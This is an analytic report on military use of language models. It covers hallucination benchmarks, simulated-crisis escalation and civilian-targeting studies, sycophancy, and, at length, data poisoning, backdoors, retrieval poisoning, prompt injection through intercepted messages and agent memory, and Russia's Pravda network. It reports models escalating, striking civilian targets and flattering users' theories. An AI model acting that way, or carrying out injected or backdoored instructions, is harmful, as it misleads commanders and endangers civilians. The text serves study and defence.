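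A better model would also help unevenly. It might have handled the ship's manifest or the Arabic call correctly, but it could not have identified that a building in Minab had become a school without newer information than the database contained. This is one reason to be wary of treating all three episodes as "AI errors". If an armed force banned language models in response to the school strike, the bad entries would remain in its database. Correcting those entries would still leave the force exposed to false summaries.

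### Why the cases do not yield an error rate

Outsiders can't calculate an error rate because they know neither the number of errors nor the number of times people used the tool. The department has announced how many people use GenAI.mil, but not how many intelligence reports its analysts have written with AI, on that portal or on classified networks.

The number of errors is even harder to determine, because the public learns only about some of them. If analysts use a model N times, a fraction e of the results contain a serious error, and a fraction d of those errors become public, then:

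Expected public cases = N × e × d

Suppose there have been 100,000 AI-assisted reports and one public failure. If 1% of the reports contained a serious error and one error in 1,000 became public, we would expect one public failure. We would also expect one if 0.01% of the reports contained a serious error and one error in ten became public. The error rate is 100 times as high in the first case, but a newspaper reader could not tell from the one public failure which case was true.

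The errors that become public are also unusual. The school strike could not be hidden because it killed so many people. The ship report reached CNN because four people were willing to talk months after the event. An error is unlikely to become public if a supervisor corrects it the same morning or if nobody notices it, as may happen when a summary omits a warning. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before. This suggests that the ship report was not an isolated case, but without a count or description of the other errors, we cannot tell how common they are.

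Even a reliable error rate for the models would have to be compared with that of analysts working without them. Those analysts also produce false reports, as the *Yinhe* and Belgrade embassy cases show, and their error rate is equally unknown. The department could estimate both rates by taking a random sample of recent reports, some written with AI and some without, and having experienced analysts check each against its sources. The checkers would have to work without knowing which reports had involved AI. They would also need evidence from outside the files, since an outdated source can make a false report look sound.

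## How the models behave in tests

In controlled tests, unlike in real incidents, researchers can count both how often a model is used and how often it fails. They have measured how often language models invent facts, how far simulated crises escalate when models make the decisions, and how often models choose to attack civilians. Nearly all of these studies tested ordinary commercial models, not the versions on the US military's classified networks.

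### Invented facts

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a test of factual knowledge called AA-Omniscience, which distinguishes wrong answers from admissions of ignorance. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the current version has 3,000 unpublished questions, and each model answers them once, in its own words and without tools. The questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software, with no category for military affairs.

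Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as:

Hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers. A rate of 50% means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one half the time and otherwise declined or answered only in part. It does not mean that half of all the model's answers are false.

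The rates differ widely between leading models. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), published in late October, gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% and its cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol at 55%. With this many questions, chance could move a rate near 50% by about three percentage points, which is too little to explain the gap between Google's models and the others.

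Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all the questions.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. This makes it possible to work out approximate figures for other models:

| Model | Right, per 1,000 questions | Wrong | Partial or declined | Hallucination rate |
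|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 790 | 120 | 90 | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 650 | 175 | 175 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 4% |

Claude Fable 5.2 had a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5 but gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis did not publish an exact accuracy figure for GPT-6.2 Astra in its November article, but ranked it second to Fable. That would mean it answered about 12% to 20% of the questions incorrectly.

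Which model a headquarters should prefer depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score treats each wrong answer as cancelling one right answer, and Fable scores higher on that measure. If each wrong answer instead does c times as much harm as a right answer does good, Fable scores 790 − 120c and Carbon scores 580 − 46c, which are equal when c is about 2.8. Above that value, Carbon is the better choice because it gives fewer wrong answers, although it knows less and declines more often. An intelligence section could easily be in that position, since an analyst who gets no answer will look elsewhere, but one who gets a false answer may stop searching.

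*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the test, explains that it measures recall. An analyst more often gives a model documents and asks what they contain. Error rates could be much lower on that task, but the model can also connect unrelated passages, as may have happened with the Chinese ship. Artificial Analysis also runs a test of legal work, which is a closer civilian counterpart. It checks every document a model produces against the source files and gives no credit to any that contains a serious fabrication, even if the rest is perfect.

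A model's rate can also change with its settings and from one version to the next. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate was 4% at the medium effort setting and 11% at high, which lets the model work longer on each question. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59%, up from 50% for GPT-6 Astra, even though it scored five points higher on Artificial Analysis' overall index. If the newer model also got more questions right, it may not have given more wrong answers in total. GPT-6.2 Sol did worse than its predecessor on a test of questions about software, where Artificial Analysis found it more likely to omit key facts. Staff who have learned how far to trust one version therefore cannot assume that the next will be better in every respect.

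### Escalation in simulated crises

Planning also requires judging how an opponent will react, because even a fully accurate recommendation can start a war. Researchers have studied this danger by having language models play nations in a crisis and watching for escalation, meaning steps that widen a conflict or make it more violent.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran an experiment that became a template for later tests. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. In each simulation, one language model played all eight invented nations, each of which had a history and goals. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. Another language model then summarised the consequences, and the next day started from that summary. The team tested five models in scenarios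 that began with calm, an invasion or a cyberattack, and ran each simulation ten times.

All five models escalated at first, and none reduced tensions over the course of a simulation. They also tended to build up arms, and the researchers found no pattern that predicted when a nation would escalate. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and it was the only model that had not been trained further using people's ratings of its answers. No vendor would sell such a model as an assistant. The other four, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, are long obsolete, so the experiment now matters mainly for its method.

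In 2025 Jensen and colleagues extended this work by testing seven models on 400 foreign policy scenarios. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, escalated far more than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were most aggressive when told to act for the United States or Britain. In 2026 Kenneth Payne ran games devoted to nuclear crises, whereas Rivera's team had offered nuclear attack as one option among many.

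Elbaum and Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, asked whether an ordinary user could reduce the escalation. They repeated Rivera's calm scenario with Mistral-7B, a small open model with little safety training. They expected it to escalate readily, so it would be a hard test for any remedy. Each day's actions changed an escalation score, by amounts ranging from −2 for a step such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

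Their first remedy was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of words is. If the model gives each possible next token i a raw score zᵢ, the software picks it with probability:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose there are only two possible tokens, with probabilities of 80% and 20% when the temperature, T, is 1. When T is 0.5, these become about 94% and 6%, and when T is 0.01, the software picks the more likely token almost every time.

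The second remedy was to add fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800. One version summarised research on how conflicts escalate. Another told the model to write out a strategy that balanced its goals against the risk of provoking an opponent. A third told it to write about ways to de-escalate. Elbaum and Panter ran ten simulations of each kind:

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
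|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Summary of research | not given | 8% |
| Instruction to balance goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The model made no nuclear attacks when given the de-escalation instruction. The unmodified model had averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per nation per simulation, or about six across all ten runs if eight nations took part. Those six could have come from only one or two runs, so this result is weaker evidence than the fall in the average score. Even with the best remedies, tensions rose over the 14 days, though the final day's score was about 40% lower than without them.

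Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are "premature". They also think adoption is inevitable and would rather give users practical advice than warnings. Their results do show that some of the escalation in earlier experiments came from careless set-up, not from a fixed property of the models. This helps the case for adoption, because a headquarters can change a prompt in minutes.

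But the experiment does not show that the remedies produce good strategy. The scoring did not measure whether a nation achieved its goals, so a government that gave up its territory without a fight would have scored very well. Commanders sometimes need to escalate, or at least credibly threaten to, and a model told to look for peaceful options may undervalue deterrence. The instruction worked because the model did what the prompt asked, so an officer who asked for bold options could presumably increase escalation with an equally short instruction.

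Lowering the temperature also has a limited effect on judgement. It makes a model choose its most probable action more often, which helps if that action is mild and the violent choices were rare. But if the model's most probable response to an invasion is a missile strike, a low temperature will produce the strike nearly every time. Jensen's team set the temperature to zero for all seven models, and some still escalated far more than others.

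### Unlawful and harmful targets

A model can also recommend the wrong target in a war that has already begun. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute adapted Rivera's method to measure this. Drinkall tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 because the US military was buying or adapting models from these companies.

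Each simulation lasted 14 turns and had six unnamed nations, all played by the same model, in a conflict fought largely from the air. Each nation chose three actions per turn from a list of 30. Half of these actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian ones and five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each model, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, for a total of 90.

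The measures come from the law of war and US military practice. The principle of distinction requires commanders to attack only military objectives. Strikes on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals and refugee camps, would break that rule, and Drinkall's civilian target rate is the average number of these strikes per simulation. The dual-use target rate is the same average for strikes on mixed targets, which can be lawful only if the object contributes to the enemy's military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Even then, the commander must weigh the expected harm to civilians and try to reduce it.

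The other two measures estimate deaths. US commanders have used a non-combatant casualty value, which is the number of civilian deaths they expect from a strike. A strike needs higher-level approval if its value is above a set limit, which was reportedly 30 in Iraq in 2003. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a simulated value by averaging the deaths in three real attacks on the same type of target. A bridge counts as 5, a railway station as 30, a commercial airport as 64 and a hospital as 210. The third measure is a model's average value per strike, and the fourth is the value of the worst strike in each simulation, averaged across simulations.

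All three models attacked civilians in some simulations:

| Model | Simulations with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | about two-thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one-third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one-sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The numbers in the third column are small compared with the 252 choices in each simulation, in which six nations choose three actions on each of 14 turns. A program that picked at random would attack civilian targets about 42 times per simulation, so even LLaMA 3.1 strongly avoided them. The models avoided dual-use targets much less, which suggests that they treated the two kinds differently. Even a low count matters legally, because one deliberate attack on a hospital is a war crime regardless of how many other hospitals the attacker spared.

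The strikes also came in clusters. Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.90 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, but 25 of its 30 simulations had none, so the other five averaged more than five each. A short trial could easily miss this behaviour. If one simulation in six contains a civilian strike, ten simulations have about a 16% chance of containing none.

Drinkall argues that choosing a model for military planning is also a choice about legal and moral risk. The evidence supports this for LLaMA 3.1, which was significantly more likely than GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 to attack civilians at least once. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were too close to tell apart with 30 simulations each. The differences in expected deaths are less clear. LLaMA 3.1 averaged 28.4 expected deaths per strike and Gemini 2.5 averaged 17.6, but after correcting for multiple comparisons, only the difference between LLaMA 3.1 and GPT-4o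 was statistically significant. The region in which the simulation was set had no detectable effect on attacks on civilians, though two of the models hit dual-use targets less often in the South China Sea.

Average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall sees this as a warning about using models repeatedly as a war develops. That is plausible, but the same model ran every nation in a given simulation, and each nation was reacting to attacks by the others. The rise could reflect retaliation in a worsening war more than a drift in the model's standards. An experiment could separate these explanations by showing the same late crisis to a model with no memory of the earlier turns.

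The average also does not reflect the number of strikes. A nation that bombs ten bridges has an average of 5 and a total of 50, while one that bombs a single airport has an average of 64. Strikes on military targets have no casualty value, although a real attack on a weapons factory can kill many civilians nearby. Drinkall presents the values as a way to compare models, not to predict deaths.

A more basic limit is that the list labelled every target, so a model that chose to strike a "civilian hospital" had that description in its input. The test can therefore show whether a model will select a target labelled civilian, but not whether it would recognise a civilian building that a database lists as military, as in Minab.

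The problem seems to persist in newer models. Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026) found that leading models usually complied when asked to find people and targets in drone and satellite images, and often targeted civilians.

### Answers that change, and answers that agree

Staff also need to know whether asking again or rephrasing the question would have produced the same advice. In the escalation experiments, Elbaum and Panter used the same model and an identical starting prompt at temperature 1, and got total scores per nation from about 1 to 12. An officer who ran the simulation once could have seen a fairly calm crisis or a very violent one, with no sign that the other was possible.

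Lowering the temperature to 0.01 narrowed the range to between about 1 and 5. That makes the advice more predictable but not more correct, because a model can repeat the same mistake every time. The planners at US Forces Japan learned most from comparing drafts that failed in different places, which a staff could not do if every draft were the same. Variation is most dangerous when a staff asks only once and assumes the model would always give that answer.

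The wording of a prompt affects the results, as chance does. The de-escalation instruction added less than 3% to the length of the prompt and cut the average score by more than half. The instruction was meant to change what the model considered, so this result does not show that a harmless rewording would have the same effect. In a real headquarters, however, it may be hard to tell a harmless rewording from one that changes the model's task. "How can we deter an attack?" and "How can we avoid a war?" could both describe a commander's aim but may lead a model towards different actions.

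A stricter test would change how a question is presented but keep its meaning the same. AA-Symmetry, a general test from Artificial Analysis, checks whether a model's decision holds when someone reorders or rewords the options, or turns the question into its negative. If a model ranks a blockade above air strikes when the blockade is listed first, but ranks air strikes higher when they are listed first, its ranking depends on the order of the options rather than their merits. With a few extra prompts, a staff could run the same check on its own courses of action before showing a commander the model's ranking.

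The models also tend to agree with their users, a tendency known as sycophancy. This is partly because people often rate agreement highly during training. For an intelligence analyst, sycophancy could be worse than random error. Random errors vary, so asking the same question several times may expose them. A sycophantic model favours the theory the analyst already holds, so each new answer can look like further confirmation.

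Neither the escalation experiments nor Drinkall's benchmark measures this, because no user in them expresses an opinion for the model to agree with. Analysts could measure it by giving a model the same set of intelligence reports twice. In one version the user would say the ship is probably carrying weapons parts, and in the other that it probably isn't. Repeating this over many cases gives a simple measure:

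Effect of the user's opinion = share of answers finding weapons parts when the user expects them − share finding them when the user does not

A result of zero would mean that the user's opinion made no difference, while a result of 30 percentage points would mean that it changed the finding in at least three cases out of ten. The test should include cases where the user is right, since a model that always disagrees would be no more useful than one that always agrees. Until someone publishes such a test on realistic intelligence material, analysts have good reason to leave their own theories out of the questions they ask a model.

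### From simulated crises to real headquarters

How well these results apply to the department's own systems depends partly on how those systems differ from the tested ones. The models in the escalation and targeting studies are at least a generation old, and the small one that Elbaum and Panter used was never among the best. Newer models follow instructions better, which could make them more restrained when prompted carefully and more dangerous when prompted carelessly. The old escalation scores may therefore not apply to newer models, whose own scores may not be better.

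Military versions may also have different training. Drinkall lists Defense Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3 that Scale AI adapted for strategic planning and generating courses of action, and Thunderforge, a 2025 project to bring AI agents into planning at the US commands for the Pacific and Europe. He argues that harmful tendencies are hard to train out of a model, so they could plausibly survive the adaptation. Elbaum and Panter reduced escalation without any retraining, which gives some reason for optimism. Neither argument replaces a test of the adapted model. Military training could also make a model worse, for instance if a vendor removes refusals that now stop it from proposing unlawful strikes.

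The scenarios differ from staff work in ways that probably make the models look more aggressive. Half the actions on Drinkall's list were strikes, and he acknowledges that this may have encouraged violence. He also cites a hypothesis from research on human wargames that abstract, computer-assisted games produce more escalation because they hide the deaths and suffering war causes. Choosing from a list of short action names is a very abstract game. The models in these studies also acted as governments whose choices took effect at once, whereas a planning staff would receive a suggestion that someone would have to approve.

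Other simplifications may make the models look better than they would be in real use. Drinkall's scenario left out random events and uncertain information. In a real crisis, reports conflict and some are false, so a model that behaves well with clear information may fail.

None of these experiments put human officers through the same scenario, so the results cannot show that a headquarters would make worse decisions with a model than without one. They are much better suited to showing that a particular failure is possible and to comparing models under the same conditions. That comparison is already useful to someone choosing between vendors.

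The department could fill many of these gaps at modest cost. It has the adapted models, the real prompts and officers who could play the same scenarios. It could write action lists with fewer strikes, add false reports, and repeat all the tests whenever a vendor supplies a new version of a model. Drinkall's method suits this because it needs only a scenario, a list of actions and a way of counting the results.

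## Whether adversaries can poison the data

Those tests measured mistakes that models make without interference, but an adversary who knows that a headquarters relies on a language model has a reason to cause more. Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a model is trained on or looks up, so that its answers change. Some poisoning plants a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as a particular name in the user's question. In a related attack, prompt injection, the adversary puts text in material a model reads, and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction.

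Hostile text could reach a military model by four routes:

| Route | What the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Public text used in first training | Control of web pages that a vendor later collects | Possibly as long as the model is in use |
| Data used for later tuning | Access to the training examples, for instance through an insider or a supplier | Until the vendor retrains or replaces the model |
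| Documents fetched by retrieval | A way to get a document into the collection | Until someone removes the document |
| Instructions hidden in material the model reads | A way to get a message, file or web page in front of the model | Usually one task, but longer if an agent stores the instruction |

### Public text used in first training

Vendors take much of their training text from the web, where anyone can publish. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of that text, such as 0.1%, which becomes impractical as training sets grow. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They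 trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set.

At every size, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents the attack failed. A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, which gives the following shares:

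Poisoned tokens = 250 × 1,680 = 420,000

Share for the largest model = 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%

Share for the smallest model = 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%

About one token in 620,000 in the largest model's training set was poisoned. If an attacker had needed to poison 0.1% of that set, they would have had to supply about 155,000 poisoned documents.

The planted behaviour was harmless. The model produced gibberish when the trigger phrase appeared and wrote normally otherwise. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it during training. An officer would notice a page of gibberish at once, whereas an adversary would want the model to leave out a warning or favour a wrong conclusion. Nobody has shown that 250 documents could do that. In a smaller experiment on an existing open model, the team planted a switch from English to German, which is nearly as obvious as gibberish.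 Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. When they continued training on clean text alone, the German backdoor slowly weakened. Their largest model was small by current standards; a 2024 version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters. The experiment is good evidence that a bigger training set alone does not protect a model, but much weaker evidence that an adversary could steer ChatGPT with 250 web pages.

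Getting text into a training set can be cheap. *AI Data Security* (2025), published by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, describes two weaknesses that attackers could exploit. First, some datasets are lists of web addresses, and anyone who takes over a lapsed address controls what later users download from it. The agencies put the cost of an effective attack on such lists at between $60 and about $1,000, but their examples are collections of captioned images, so the prices are only a rough guide for text. Second, Wikipedia publishes copies of itself at known times, so an attacker can time a malicious edit to be copied before volunteers reverse it. The report cites an estimate that an attacker could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

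An attacker using this route still cannot know whether the poisoned data will affect the model a command uses. Vendors filter what they collect, and the command may have switched to another vendor's model by the time the poisoned one is ready. The attacker also needs a trigger that staff will type but testers will not. The route is therefore better suited to slightly damaging many models than to misleading a particular headquarters.

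### Data used for later tuning

Tuning sets are far smaller than the web, and they shape how a model responds to requests. Souly and colleagues tuned a small Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. The backdoor's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and it changed little when the ordinary data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000. They found the same pattern when they tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. Without the trigger, the poisoned Llama model refused harmful requests and did about as well on standard tests as a clean one, so an evaluator who did not know the trigger would probably have approved it.

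Adding clean data can even make poisoned data more effective. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these lists, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the resulting model answered 72% of questions from "Michael" in German, and none of the questions from other names or no name.

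They explain this with a simple regression model. In a stripped-down version, the model's tendency to use German depends on two features of a prompt:

German score = a × (prompt asks for numbers) + b × (prompt mentions Michael)

Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. Both are always present in the poisoned lists, so training on them establishes only that the weights on the number task (a) and the name Michael (b) add up to 1. If the model attributes the German to the number task, b stays near zero and an ordinary question from Michael gets an English answer. Adding clean lists, which include the number task but no mention of Michael and no German, pushes a to zero and therefore b to 1.

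The effect also appeared with data other than number lists. With 600 examples of obsolete American bird names, the model adopted the manner of a 19th-century speaker in about 8% of its answers to Michael, and adding 20,000 examples of current bird names raised this to 72%. The effect was weaker for harmful behavior. Examples of cheating on tests, diluted with normal answers, raised the rate of misaligned responses from 6.7% to 15.7%, and only when the model was given the instruction that had accompanied the cheating. The clean data also had to resemble the poison closely. The study used small models and deliberately arranged datasets, so it does not show that anyone could do this to a military model. However, it undermines a natural safety check, in which a contractor trains a test model on each supplier's data separately and accepts any batch that does no harm.

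An attacker using this route needs an insider or a supplier whose work the vendor trusts. Souly and colleagues note that vendors often get tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary might infiltrate, but that few people have studied how practical this is. When a company adapts a model for military use, as with Defense Llama, it adds another set of tuning examples and another group of people with access to them. Ordinary users are a smaller concern on GenAI.mil, at least with ChatGPT, because OpenAI does not train its models on what they type there.

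### Documents fetched by retrieval

Retrieval lets an attacker change a model's answers without altering the model. In *PoisonedRAG*, the best-known demonstration, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose questions and a false answer for each, then wrote short texts to support the false answers. To work, a text had to be close enough in meaning to the question for the software to fetch it, and it then had to lead the model to the false answer.

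Five planted texts per question produced the false answer about 90% of the time. On one collection of roughly 2.7 million clean texts, they did so 97% of the time, although the simulated attacker could not read the collection or query the model. The size of the collection gave little protection because the model receives only the few passages that best match the question. If the software fetches five passages and an attacker wrote all of them, the model receives no accurate passage to compare them with. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported an attack that needs only one text per question and outperforms earlier attacks.

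These experiments mostly used factual questions with short answers, and the attacker knew the questions beforehand. An enemy cannot know exactly what an intelligence section will ask, but some questions are easy to guess, such as where a brigade is or whether a port is open. Models have improved since 2024, and newer ones may be better at detecting conflicts between passages, but this helps only if the software has also fetched a true passage.

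If the collection holds foreign news and public posts, an attacker only has to publish something that the staff will gather. Planting text in a classified collection requires an insider, as Zou and colleagues point out for company databases, or a deception that gets a false document into the reporting through normal channels. Armies have long tried such deceptions. In 1943 British intelligence left false invasion plans on a corpse off the Spanish coast, and German intelligence believed them.

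Intelligence agencies guard against this danger by grading their sources, but a retrieval system can lose the grades. If the software splits a report into passages, a sentence about a brigade may reach the model without the note that its source is doubtful. Deleting a false document stops it from influencing new answers directly, but other reports may already have repeated its claim. If those reports were added to the same collection, the claim now appears to have several sources.

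### Instructions hidden in what the model reads

A prompt injection places instructions in the material a model processes, whereas a poisoned document gives it false facts. The attack is possible because a language model receives the user's request and the material to be processed as one string of tokens. The model is trained to follow the request and treat the rest as material, but it does not always distinguish between them. Foreign Policy gives the military example of hostile text in an email or an intercepted enemy message, which could make a model abandon its instructions and follow the attacker's.

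Intercepted messages are an unusually good way to deliver poisoned text. Most organisations can reduce the danger by keeping untrusted text away from their models, but an intelligence agency exists to collect text from hostile people. An enemy who suspects interception doesn't need access to any US network, because the agency will bring the poisoned message in itself.

Sources differ on how well defences work. Zou and colleagues cite studies in which software detected injected instructions with few misses and few false alarms. They consider false facts harder to detect because the texts containing them look like ordinary documents. Foreign Policy writes that robust defences do not yet exist. Both accounts can be true if the detectors did well against the instructions in those studies but attackers can write new ones that escape detection. Yorkman and Reith's 2025 survey from the Air Force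 Institute of Technology, *Cybersecurity Challenges and Mitigations for LLMs in DoD Applications*, similarly finds that keyword filters do little against prompts written to avoid the flagged words.

The harm depends on what the model can do. A model that only summarises can produce a bad summary, and the effect usually ends with the task, but an agent can also move files or send messages. Foreign Policy describes security researchers who used a website to plant instructions in a model's stored memory, which gave them lasting access and let them extract data. In another experiment it cites, one compromised agent could spread an infection through a network of up to a million agents. Limiting an agent's permissions is therefore more dependable than trying to detect attacks. For example, an agent that prepares a summary does not need permission to delete the reports it read.

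### Russia's Pravda network

The best-documented attempt to influence chatbots through public text is the Russian Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed to be aimed at chatbots rather than people. The Decoder reports that one of the sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which is consistent with that warning.

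NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reports that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33% of the time, debunked them about 48% of the time, and otherwise gave no clear answer. NewsGuard took this as proof that the network had infected Western AI, and pointed to the 3.6 million articles the network published in 2024. But that figure does not show how much of the material any model absorbed.

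Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. In April 2025 they asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions, each four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones meant to get past safety filters, and for counting answers that repeated a claim while flagging it as disinformation.

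They attribute the citations to data voids, subjects that reliable sources barely cover. On this view, the chatbots cited Pravda because their searches found little else. The three questions about widely debunked claims produced no Pravda citations in 96 answers. Five questions taken from NewsGuard produced 14 citations in 160 answers, and five about details found only in Pravda stories produced 20 in 160.

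This is convincing about what most users will encounter, but weaker as an argument against deliberate manipulation. Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful manipulation would show up across all kinds of questions, but an intelligent propagandist would concentrate on subjects that few other sources cover, which would produce the same results. They acknowledge that people can create data voids on purpose, and Lawfare describes how propagandists exploit them by repeating distinctive terms across many sites. The study also covered only 13 questions on one day. A later informal check by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) found that ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the claims NewsGuard had tested, which suggests that the vendors or the available sources had improved on those two.

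The dispute matters more to intelligence analysts than to ordinary readers. Analysts work in data voids because they study narrow questions about places and people that the press ignores. A 5% average across both famous and obscure claims may therefore understate their exposure.

All of this concerns chatbots that search the web while answering. In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, tried to investigate whether Pravda has influenced what models learn in training. It searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 English-language Pravda articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Comparing that total with the 250 documents in the backdoor experiment would be misleading, because those documents all taught one response to one trigger, while the Pravda pages make many different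 claims.

DFRLab could not test whether a model had absorbed them, because the training data for the large open model it used ended in December 2023, before most of them existed. Older material gave mixed results. When given the opening of a 2023 article from the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. Yet the model reproduced nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages, so being in the archive is not enough to get into a model. Completing an article from its first sentence also doesn't show that the model would state the article's claims as fact when asked about Ukraine.

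### Whether anyone has attacked a military model

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an adversary poisoning a language model in military use. The false report about a Chinese ship has ordinary explanations, and nobody has suggested that China or Iran planted it. The lack of a public case is some evidence against crude attacks, which would have caused visible trouble. It is weaker evidence against careful ones, because a working backdoor shows no sign until its trigger appears, and the department would be unlikely to announce that it had found one.

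Adversaries' motive for poisoning data is easier to establish. *The Data Is the Target* (Sam Bresnick and Emelia Probasco, 2026) argues that military reliance on AI analysis makes corrupting data a possible strategy of war. *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), a post on the website of West Point's Lieber Institute, urges the United States to secretly poison its adversaries' AI systems. If American writers see an advantage in poisoning data, planners in Moscow and Beijing presumably do too.

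Of the four routes, retrieval and prompt injection are the most plausible against a planning or intelligence staff, since an adversary can aim them at a current operation and needs only to produce text that the staff will collect. Corrupting the tuning data could do more lasting damage but requires an insider or a compromised supplier. Poisoning the public web is easy but hard to direct at a particular target. This ranking is based on the access each attack requires, not on any record of real attacks on armed forces.

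### What the defences leave open

Yorkman and Reith recommend that the department develop models in isolated environments. Isolation makes it harder for outsiders to alter tuning data or a document collection, and it limits what a hijacked agent can send out. It doesn't protect against poisoned text that the vendor collected before the model arrived. An isolated classified network also has to import intelligence to be useful, so false documents and hidden instructions can still get in. *Regulating LLMs in Warfare*, a Stanford policy memo by Solomon, goes further and would allow only models trained on data that the government has cleared. This would prevent adversaries from poisoning models through public text, but it would also effectively rule out the commercial models the department has bought, because their makers train them on the web.

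The NSA guidance puts most weight on records of where data came from. It recommends a signed log that users can add to but not rewrite, and cryptographic hashes, short codes calculated from a file that no longer match if anyone changes it. These measures can reveal tampering after a file enters the collection, but not whether the file was already false when it arrived. They may be most useful after an attack, when investigators need to find everything else from the same source. For models trained elsewhere, the agencies want vendors to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, but this wouldn't cover material the vendor failed to detect.

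Filtering removes suspicious material before a model learns from it or reads it. The NSA concedes that filtering at the scale of the web remains a "best-effort endeavor". Among other measures, it suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many websites, but a network that publishes the same story on 150 sites is well placed to pass that test. Blocking the sites by name works for a while, but Euromaidan Press' *Russian propaganda network Pravda tricks 33% of AI responses in 49 countries* notes that the network keeps adding new ones. Its material also spreads through more respectable sites. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Pravda links among Wikipedia's sources and in notes that X users attach to misleading posts. A filter that looks for offending words would also have found none in lists of numbers written by a model told to speak German.

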